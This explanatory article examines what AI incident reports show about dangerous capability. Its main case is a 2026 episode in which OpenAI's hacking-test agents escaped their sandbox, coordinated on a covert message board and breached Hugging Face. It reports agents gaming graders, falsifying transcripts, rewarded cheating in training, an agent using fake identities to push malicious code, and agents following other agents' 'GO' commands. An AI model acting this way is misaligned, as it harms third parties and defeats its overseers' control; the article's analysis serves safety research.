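# AI Incident Reports as Evidence of Dangerous Capability

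## What incident reports and capability tests are each meant to do

An AI incident report describes an unintended harmful event involving an AI system, why it happened, and what the people responsible will change. A capability evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do under set conditions. Incident reports are modeled on those in aviation, medicine and computer security, while capability evaluations are modeled on the benchmarks AI researchers use to compare systems. In 2026, AI systems taking hacking tests attacked real companies and people that nobody had told them to target, and the reports of these incidents also showed how well the systems could hack. In the best-known case, in July, systems being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

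### Basic terms

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines an AI agent as a model connected to tools that acts across many steps on its own. For example, an agent repairing a faulty program reads the code, edits it, runs it, looks at the error and tries again, without a person approving each step.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that should keep an agent away from other systems. OpenAI ran its hacking tests in a sandbox where the agents could install software packages through an internal server but had no direct connection to the internet.

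A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about when someone finds or uses it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the agents had found one in that internal server and used it to get online. OpenAI reported the flaw to the server software's maker, which is the first step in coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes details only after a fix or a deadline.

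A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or components they already trust. In a different test that July, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The attempt failed, but if it had worked, people who installed the project could also have installed the malicious code.

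### Two kinds of document

When the Hugging Face attack came to light, outsiders had three documents to work from, according to Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. One was a capability evaluation, a May 2026 research paper describing the test that the agents had been taking. The other two were incident reports. Hugging Face gave notice that an unidentified AI agent had breached its systems, and five days later OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own.

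*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) sets AI agents 898 tasks, each based on a known flaw in real software: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and must develop these into a working attack. To succeed, it has to retrieve a secret string, the "flag", that it can reach only by running code it has no permission to run. A second AI agent reads the log to check that the attack used the assigned flaw. Each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, and in the main experiment the software's standard defences were off.

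Under those conditions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (about 17%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120 (about 13%), while five other models solved between 4 and 54. When the researchers reran the successes with the defences on, 45 of Mythos Preview's and 21 of GPT-5.5's still worked. Knowing these conditions makes it fairly clear what the numbers cover. They are probably underestimates, because Mythos Preview was still adding successes when the researchers extended the limit to six hours. Wang and colleagues also note that some of the flaws may not be exploitable by anyone.

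An incident report starts from an unplanned event and works backwards to its causes. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, for example, describes how agents got out of their sandbox while trying to solve their test tasks and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. It also sets out a plan covering containment, monitoring, incident response and alignment, meaning the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Such admissions are much of what makes incident reports useful to other laboratories, which may be overlooking the same signals.

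| | Capability evaluation | Incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Researchers, the developer or an outside tester | The organisation whose system failed, the one it harmed, or an investigator |
| For whom | Developers planning safeguards, other researchers, governments | Victims, defenders of similar systems, regulators, the public |
| What it answers | How often does the model succeed at this task, under these conditions? | What went wrong, whom did it hurt, and what will prevent a repeat? |
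| What a good one contains | Task, conditions, number of runs, success rate | Cause, harm, remedy |
| Who chose the conditions | The tester, beforehand | Nobody, or not for this purpose |

An incident report can be useful without a denominator, the number of runs or agents in which the event could have happened, because even a single break-in needs explaining. Some reports give one anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the evaluation in which Mythos 5 went after the open-source project. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* cautions that this figure, about 8% of runs, does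 not carry over to commercial AI, because the institute had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards.

Incident reports can also serve the purpose of a capability evaluation. OpenAI offered the preliminary findings in its first notice partly to "help calibrate on what models are now capable of". The notice was therefore also a capability demonstration, meaning any published evidence that a model can do something, whether or not it came from a planned test.

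### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how often it does something when nothing requires it to. For example, a locksmith has the capability to open most of the front doors on a street but no propensity to open them uninvited.

Capability testers try to give the model no reason to hold back, so they ask for the attack outright and supply what the model needs. A working attack in ExploitGym is therefore evidence that the model can produce one, but not that it would do so unasked. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, phrases the question of propensity as "Would AI agents attempt harmful actions?" It grades incidents on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, and what it did to avoid detection.

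A successful attack that nobody asked for is evidence of both capability and propensity. It shows that the agent can do such a thing and sometimes will without being told to. The evidence of capability is stronger, because one success is enough to establish that a feat is possible in the circumstances where it occurred, provided no human helped. Propensity is a rate, and one event is very weak evidence about a rate unless we also know how many opportunities the agent had. The agent's reasons matter as well. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action alone cannot establish misalignment, since the model may have acted for benign reasons, and that researchers who investigated alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

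Replaying an incident can narrow the gap between incident reports and capability tests. Kumari reported that Anthropic restarted the open-source attack from one point in the transcript, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, against 0 to 13% for three other models in similar conditions. The 83% applies only to runs that have already reached that point, so it is not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks strangers during tests. The large difference between the models does suggest that the situation alone did not produce the attack.

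Evidence of propensity can also come with very little evidence of capability. In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran them, and no email leaked. Writing such scripts doesn't take much skill, but the episode is clearly relevant to the question of what agents do unasked.

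### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Commercial models have several layers of protection against misuse. Developers train the models to refuse some requests and add separate filters, called classifiers, to find and block dangerous exchanges. In a reduced-safeguard test, the evaluator weakens or removes such layers to measure the most a model can do.

With the filters off, GPT-5.5 produced its 120 successful attacks in ExploitGym. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on and used the default prompt, it produced none. In 88.2% of cases the filters stopped the agent before it used any tools, and in the rest it never got beyond preliminary scouting. A developer who tested only the filtered version would learn that the filter works, but not what the model can do without it. Developers need to know this because users find ways around filters, a thief might run a stolen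 copy without them, and developers themselves lift them for approved security researchers, which is how Wang and colleagues got their results. OpenAI says it measures the underlying ability to design appropriate safeguards. Such measurements also help a developer judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability in its safety policy that triggers stricter protection.

Even with the filters removed, GPT-5.4 declined 36 of the tasks on safety grounds, and GLM-5.1, a model from a Chinese developer, declined 23.

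The drawback of testing without filters is that a filter that would stop a malicious customer would often stop a straying agent too. Without it, the sandbox is the main barrier between an agent told to hack and everyone else's computers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, METR thought it likely that the missing classifiers would have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not assess this. OpenAI went further and maintained that its product guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in that answer, since its customers use the guarded version, but the ExploitGym results with filters on also support it.

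Difficult tests add a second hazard, because an agent that cannot solve its task may look for ways to cheat. According to METR, the benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be broken with the assigned flaw, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. Some had enough computing budget to keep looking for days. Cheating on an arithmetic test spoils a score, but an agent taking a hacking test already has the skills and tools to break into systems, and it may expect to find the answers on a system that belongs to somebody else.

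AISI had even fewer barriers between its agents and the public. Its *Incident Report* describes the testing conditions as "deliberately permissive", with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled.

### What "unprompted" means

OpenAI had told the agents in the Hugging Face case to attack software, but not the software or the company that they did attack. "Unprompted" here means outside the target or method that the operators gave the agent, even if the task was offensive. According to METR, the instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw in its target and warned that any other approach would count as a failure. The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope.

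Milder cases also fit the definition. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 captured the flag on 210 tasks but used the assigned flaw on only 120 of them. Mythos Preview captured it on 226 and used the assigned flaw on 157. In the remaining runs, the agents broke into the intended program by another route, most often through a neighbouring flaw they noticed while studying the assigned one. Wang and colleagues did not count these runs as successes but considered them an important sign of capability, though they cautioned that agents may already have known of flaws in older software. A planned test had therefore recorded agents departing from their assigned method two months before the July attack, inside a test environment where this harmed no one.

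OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that, during training on May 8, had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files it could not reach. The agent tried to break into the package server to get online, and failed. Because nothing about a spreadsheet task suggests an attack, the episode is arguably better evidence of propensity than a hacking test can supply, but it is much weaker evidence of capability.

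An agent can act unprompted without breaking a rule. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet, so the first intrusions look more like the result of a gap in the instructions than defiance of them. The later findings are harder to explain that way, because AISI reported that Mythos 5 kept attempting attacks even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no part in the test. It can also be unclear whether an act was unprompted. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were exchanging messages, and METR noted that some may have interpreted requests from other agents as instructions, so an act that OpenAI did not prompt may still have seemed prompted to the agent.

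Three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, defined a "control incident" in voluntary guidance of October 16, 2026. As Eurasia Review describes it, the term means a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or adversary. Whether an action qualifies depends on who, if anyone, directed it and which limit the agent crossed. An investigator can often establish both from records without first determining the agent's goal.

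Pinsent Masons also reported that some commentators suspected the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. Nothing in METR's inquiry supports that, but the suspicion is easy to understand when a company's account of its own failure also describes how powerful its product is. Three questions remain: what an incident report can prove about capability when nobody designed the event as a test, how the choice of what to publish changes what outsiders learn, and whether the developer or someone with less at stake should make that choice.

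## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and its successive accounts

OpenAI's agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Over the following six weeks, the two companies and outside investigators published accounts of what had happened, each correcting or adding to the previous one. The chronology below comes mostly from two documents published on August 26: OpenAI's technical report and METR's inquiry with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

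### From a note in May to the breach in July

On May 7, OpenAI started testing the model that would drive most of the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). It was a research model for internal use, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to persist at hard tasks and to work with other agents.

Some training tasks that month required files that the agents could not fetch. On May 12, one agent left a note in Artifactory, the internal package server, asking whether another agent could upload a missing file. Others found such notes and left their own, and the server gradually became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By May 26, some of them had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet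 access. According to OpenAI, however, the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not know about the message board.

ExploitGym agents took administrator control of the server on June 26. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff who investigated traced the activity to the test. They saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the wider network, but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it went down. After another alert on July 5, responders discovered the agents' administrator access. OpenAI took the server offline and rebuilt it, which erased the message board. Hacking tests resumed on July 7.

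METR found that on July 8 OpenAI began the next round, a set of ExploitGym experiments that launched tens of thousands of agents. Some soon got back online through a different flaw and started a new message board. About 1,200 agents used it over the next five days, usually because they were stuck on tasks that may have no solution, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At first they mostly asked for help, but they soon began dividing up the work, and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments.

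On July 9 an agent broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and the agents used it as a base outside OpenAI. On July 10 another agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. Early on July 11 the agents used a malicious dataset to extract secrets from Hugging Face's production servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters, or groups of linked servers. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, roughly 95% of them running on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack ended on July 13, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

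When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, the agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own research systems. On July 19 an alert about unusual use of server credentials led OpenAI to begin shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On July 20 responders searching the agents' files found Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which had also turned up the name of OpenAI's server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies that exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

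### Six weeks of accounts

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16. It reported that an "autonomous agent framework" had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and could describe the route of the attack, but it did not know which model was behind the attack and offered no motive.

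On July 21 OpenAI identified the attacker as its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". It described them as fixated on solving ExploitGym and credited its security team with discovering the activity. The team did find the attack on OpenAI's own systems on July 19, but the breach of Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites Reuters' sources as saying that the attacker had gone unidentified for about a week.

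OpenAI's post also left out the message board, the July outage and the June alert. The company had promised only preliminary findings, and a two-day-old investigation could not have covered everything. But OpenAI later disclosed that in the first hours of July 20 its responders had disabled 311 repositories on the server that agents were using for messages. So at least some of its staff knew a day before the post that the agents had been communicating.

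By July 24, executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more detail, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report. Security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that he thought the post was mainly publicity and only secondarily an admission of fault.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates Hugging Face's second account, a forensic timeline, to July 27. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, recommended it a day later as a crash course in modern attack methods. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* highlights how the attacker rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. Schneier (2026), in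 *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Hugging Face still wrote of "the agent" in the singular, presumably because it could count the actions that reached its servers but not the agents behind them. It then corrected its own timeline too, revising the length of the campaign and the description of the datasets and, on July 30, what it had written about third parties.

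OpenAI revised its post on July 28. It now described the "pre-release model" as a research prototype that it had never intended to release, and stated that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement did not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part but was already available to the public, or activity on OpenAI's own systems. In August OpenAI added that on July 19 agents running on another internal model, from the same family as its next release, Astra, had used material left behind by the earlier agents to regain administrator control of OpenAI's server. The July 28 update also disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. On July 29 OpenAI named its outside advisers as the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood.

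The events of May and June first became public on August 5, when two OpenAI researchers spoke at Black Hat, a security conference. Axios reported from the talk that the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems weeks before they reached Hugging Face, and that they had rebuilt their message board two days after OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem.

On August 26 OpenAI published its technical report and a summary post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These added the June 27 alert and the late May sighting to the earlier accounts. OpenAI conceded in the report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but changed this to "should" in the post. METR published its inquiry the same day, giving the number of agents and a different interpretation of their motive, though OpenAI had limited what METR could examine and publish.

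| | Earlier account | Later account | What it does to the reading of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | A "pre-release model" more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, July 21) | A research prototype never meant for release (OpenAI, July 28), similar in scale to Sol (OpenAI, August 26) | The attack did not preview a product about to go on sale. The prototype's extra ability probably owes more to its training than to its size. |
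| Discovery | OpenAI's security team found the activity (OpenAI, July 21) | Alerts on June 27 and July 5 came first (OpenAI, August 26) | Weeks of activity are weak evidence of stealth, because staff had seen the signs and let the tests go on. |
| Scale | A combination of models (OpenAI, July 21) | About 1,200 agents in communication, about 700 of them attacking (METR, August 26) | The feat belongs to a large group with a large computing budget. It does not show that one agent could do the same. |
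| Motive | Theft of the test's answers (OpenAI, July 21; Hugging Face, July 27) | Mainly an attempt to understand the scorer (METR, August 26) | The agents were skilled at breaking in but misjudged what they needed. |
| Origin | An event of July (OpenAI, July 21) | Related behaviour in training since May, some of it rewarded (OpenAI, August 26) | The agents had practised parts of what they did. |

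The change in scale matters most for anyone estimating what a single model can do. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some of the progress came from agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the result. In many cases, one agent recruited these volunteers by finding agents with little budget left and pressing them to take part. METR also cautions that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted. The agents sometimes got in each other's way. OpenAI quotes a complaint on the board that one agent's constant output was blocking another's queue, and that the agent responsible had ignored requests to pause.

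The 700 agents that attacked did not make 700 separate decisions to do so. They were at most a few per cent of the agents launched, but METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Reading the board seems to have made a large difference, although the agents that went looking for it may already have been the most inclined to cheat.

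### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face inferred the motive from what the intruder did on its servers. METR, which could read the agents' recorded reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, came to a different conclusion.

METR found that within hours of starting the July message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. They could produce the answer to any of their tasks, so they had little reason to steal answers from Hugging Face. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and knew of its check for the assigned flaw. They concluded that a correct flag would fail without a convincing record of how they had obtained it. They called agents that had already seen their flag "poisoned" because they thought the scorer would find where the flag first appeared in the transcript and disqualify those agents. Hugging Face interested them because it might hold records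 of other ExploitGym runs, which they hoped would show how the scorer worked.

Their theory was wrong, because OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have submitted the flag it had worked out and passed. OpenAI confirms that the attack did not improve the score. It calls this a failed case of "metagaming", in which a model tries to get a higher grade by reasoning about how its evaluators will grade it.

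OpenAI's own documents are less consistent on this point. In the technical report, OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions and claims that the group "successfully completed its objectives". The summary post of the same day mentions the agents' worry about the scorer. METR found that the agents never achieved their main goal, a general way of getting past the scorer, during the period it studied. "Successfully" is fair if the objective was to get into Hugging Face, but getting in was only a means to an end.

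METR's reading is better supported than the earlier ones because it explains why agents that already had the answers kept going for days. But it is a judgement about what mainly drove a large group, and some agents did look for solutions. The one that broke into the Modal application did so in case an earlier test run there had solved its task. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

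The agents' fear of the scorer also explains why some tampered with their transcripts, which could look like an attempt to hide from OpenAI. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in such tampering, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified output, all of it in small tests. Whenever agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not human staff. They made little effort to disguise their reasoning, which OpenAI could have read at any time. OpenAI had software that monitors such reasoning but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

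The agents nevertheless showed some awareness of what they were doing. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that one refrained from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's infrastructure because of "huge ethical risks" but kept using its illicit access. A few refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that saw others running code on Hugging Face's servers and called it "clearly unethical".

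### What training had rewarded

One television station reported, in a headline that Straight Arrow quotes, that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own". This is true in that no person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI's review of the research model's training makes it hard to believe that the behaviour was unrelated to that training.

The model had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score. If the grader checks only the result, cheating that works scores as high as honest work. OpenAI found examples of this. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the test's setup to get the original, copied it into its answer and was rewarded. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp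 on a practice website that offered no way to set the time. It took control of the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded.

OpenAI then searched the records of one training run that had contributed to the model. Attempts to probe or exploit the surrounding infrastructure became more common as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data with agents on other tasks, increased sharply. The research model had also been in training while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. The agents that rebuilt the board on July 8 were therefore using a new method to repeat something that had been possible during part of their training.

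The agents' willingness to follow one another may also come from their training. OpenAI trains its agents to cooperate through an official collaboration tool and believes the improvised message boards grew out of that training. In one exchange OpenAI published, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission and carried on.

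The attack was unprompted, but careful developers could have had warning of it, so "spontaneous" is misleading if it implies otherwise. OpenAI had unknowingly been rewarding smaller versions of the same conduct for weeks. Other developers can check their own training records for rewarded cheating before anything escapes.

This evidence does not prove that training caused the attack. OpenAI says only that the rewarded behaviour "may have contributed". It has reported no comparison with a similar model trained without those rewards, and it had adjusted its monitors to find the behaviours that the incident had revealed. Other evidence suggests wider causes. The earliest file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote to the package server dates from April 20, before the training runs in question began, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the attack in July. OpenAI researchers also told METR that the models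 involved had a general tendency to set up unauthorised message boards.

An agent's behavior also depends on the setting it runs in. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the commercial ChatGPT, so a different setting could apparently suppress most of any tendency the model had learned in training.

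The model had been in training when agents were already exploiting this package server, so its quick escape in July may partly reflect familiarity, and it is uncertain how well it would do against an unfamiliar server. The breach of Hugging Face is better evidence of general ability, because in July the agents found and used new flaws in the company's production systems within a few days, and OpenAI has reported no earlier attack on those systems, although agents in an unrelated training workload had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May.

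### What a reader of the first account would have got wrong

In its notice of July 16, Hugging Face suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an openly downloadable one without restrictions. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Anyone who read only that notice would have assumed the attacker was a criminal, but the most active model belonged to a leading developer that had switched off its own filters for a test, and nobody had wanted the attack.

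OpenAI's first post cleared that up, and no later revision has changed its central claim that AI models found unknown flaws and used them to break into a real company's production systems. But a reader could wrongly conclude from the post that a few models, one of them close to release, had done this in a sudden burst in July. That overstates what any single agent had shown it could do. It also understates the danger from someone who deliberately runs hundreds of agents together, which one of the OpenAI speakers at Black Hat expects attackers to do in the near future.

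The reader would probably also have thought the cheating worked, since OpenAI wrote that a model had gained access to secret information it could use to cheat. The agents took files from CyberGym, a related benchmark, among other material, and METR found that their interest in Hugging Face faded partly because they had learned little of use about the scorer.

A reader relying on the July 21 post would have been most seriously mistaken about the remedy. The post called for better alignment and monitoring, but it traced the escape to a single, previously unknown software flaw, which OpenAI had reported to the software's maker for patching. A reader had no reason to doubt that such a repair would hold. But OpenAI had already made such a repair on July 6, and the agents were back on the internet within two days.

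## What an uncontrolled incident can show about capability

Even a complete and accurate account of the July attack would leave much unknown about the models' abilities, because nobody set up the event to measure them. An uncontrolled incident can prove that something is possible, but it can't show how often the same models would succeed, how much further they could have gone, or whether one model is better at it than another.

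### What one success proves

One verified success refutes the claim that an AI system can't do something. Verifying it requires confirming that the success was real and that no person helped. For the July attack, the evidence comes from Hugging Face's logs of the intrusion on its servers and OpenAI's transcripts of the agents. Neither company has reported anyone guiding the agents.

A success during an incident proves capability only under the conditions in which it occurred. In the July incident, a large group of agents shared what they found. Most ran on a research prototype, the filters were off, and the computing budget was large enough for some to run for days. The agents also found working credentials that strangers had left exposed online. Dubach separates what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted, and notes that people chose the goal, tools, computing budget and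 permissions. Without the exposed credentials, the agents would have needed another way into Hugging Face, and the incident doesn't show whether they would have found one.

The attack proves less about GPT-5.6 Sol, the smaller participant. According to OpenAI, agents on the prototype worked out the main route into Hugging Face. One Sol agent then repeated a technique from that route and ran code on another production server, but Hugging Face's controls blocked its attempts to get further. Another Sol agent used a credential from the message board. This establishes that Sol can apply a known method to a live system, but not that it could have found the method on its own.

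The attack also doesn't show the upper limit of what the agents could do. METR found that a large share of them stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, including all eleven it had identified as the main coordinators. It suspects that an outside process killed them, since they had not been discussing the end of their budgets. Nobody knows how far they would otherwise have got. The agents also left some abilities unused. One found email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. METR reports that ethical constraints stopped the agents from pursuing the idea, so the incident doesn't show how well they could have deceived someone by email.

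With enough attempts, one agent may also succeed even if each agent is very unreliable. Suppose each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way in. If OpenAI launched 20,000 of them, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. With 90,000 agents, it would be above 99.9%. Such low reliability does little to protect defenders, because an attacker who can run 20,000 agents also needs only one to succeed.

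### 700 out of how many?

About 700 agents joined the attack, and METR puts the number launched in the "tens of thousands". The share that attacked would be 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 0.8% if it launched 90,000. METR also says "at least tens of thousands", so the true rate could be lower.

The rate changes much more if we count only agents that had found the message board:

| Agents counted | How many | Share that attacked |
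|---|---|---|
| All agents launched, low reading | 20,000 | 3.5% |
| All agents launched, high reading | 90,000 | 0.8% |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

All four rates are accurate, and a headline could use any of them, but they are useful for different purposes. A developer about to repeat the experiment would want the share of all agents launched. Someone deciding whether agents should be able to message each other would be more interested in the 58% or the 90%, because most of the agents launched never found the board and so never received the invitation.

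The counts don't support a ranking of the two models either. About 95% of the attackers ran on the prototype and 5% on Sol, but the prototype may have been more inclined to attack, or OpenAI may simply have launched more copies of it. METR doesn't give the number launched for each model, but it reports that a search for agents that had touched the board returned 1,074 transcripts from the prototype and 122 from Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers were prototype agents, then roughly 62% of the prototype's agents on the board joined in, compared with 29% of Sol's. This suggests that Sol's agents joined less readily, though agents whose runs ended before July 11 had no chance to join, and the two groups may have had different budgets. Willingness to join reflects propensity and doesn't show which model is the better hacker.

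### Why 700 agents are not 700 trials

When one agent finds a way into a system and shares it, the other agents' success in using it is evidence of only one discovery. The July incident was similar. One agent found the exposed credentials and posted them, and the same agent later found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose files. According to METR, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part before that second discovery, and the share then climbed quickly to over 90%.

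Statisticians have a standard correction for results that depend on each other. If *n* agents have outcomes with an average correlation of ρ (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always do the same thing), they provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent agents. For 700 agents, that is about 10 if the correlation is only 0.1, and about 2 if it is 0.5. Nobody has measured the correlation in the July incident, but it was probably high, because one post changed the behaviour of hundreds of agents within hours.

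Treating the whole group of agents as one trial may be more sensible. OpenAI's agents took over the package server during a round of ExploitGym in late June and broke into Hugging Face during the next round in July. If we count these rounds as two trials with one break-in at an outside company, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 1% to 99%, so we know almost nothing about how often a large group of such agents would do this.

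Separate discoveries are better evidence of repeatable skill than the number of agents that used them. OpenAI describes two on the night of July 9, when one prototype agent took control of the machine hosting its sandbox and another later did the same "independently". Another discovery came on July 11, when an agent found a different way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI has not published a count of independent discoveries and failed searches, which would come much closer to measuring capability than the figure of 700.

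### What ten planned runs add

A modest planned test can supply much of what the incident lacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all of it in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write).

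Three successes in ten give a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 65%. This is very imprecise, but it estimates a rate from a known number of attempts and budget. The unfinished attempts are informative too. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI later ran openly downloadable models on the same network with the same limit and found that GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. An incident can't support that kind of comparison, because nobody gave another model the same opportunity.

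Ten attempts are still too few to distinguish models that are close in ability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Even if the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. The Decoder likewise describes the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on AISI's shorter hacking tasks as within the margin of error.

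When the results are more lopsided, a dozen runs can be enough. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. At the same 95% confidence, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above about 74%.

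GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, although Sol agents had taken part in a successful attack on a real company five months earlier, when they could draw on the discoveries of hundreds of other agents. It would have been wrong to infer from the July attack that Sol could take over a well-defended network by itself, at least in the case of Zero Energy.

Planned tests also go wrong, but the tester can find the mistake and run the test again. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that an error in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI plans to fix the error and test models starting from inside and outside the network. But nobody can rerun the July incident with a more secure package server to see whether the agents would still have got out.

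### Conditions that inflate or hide capability

Filters would have hidden how skilled OpenAI's models were, but their absence did not make the models more skilled. The July incident is therefore a fair guide to what the models can do when used without filters, though a poor one to what an ordinary customer could get from them.

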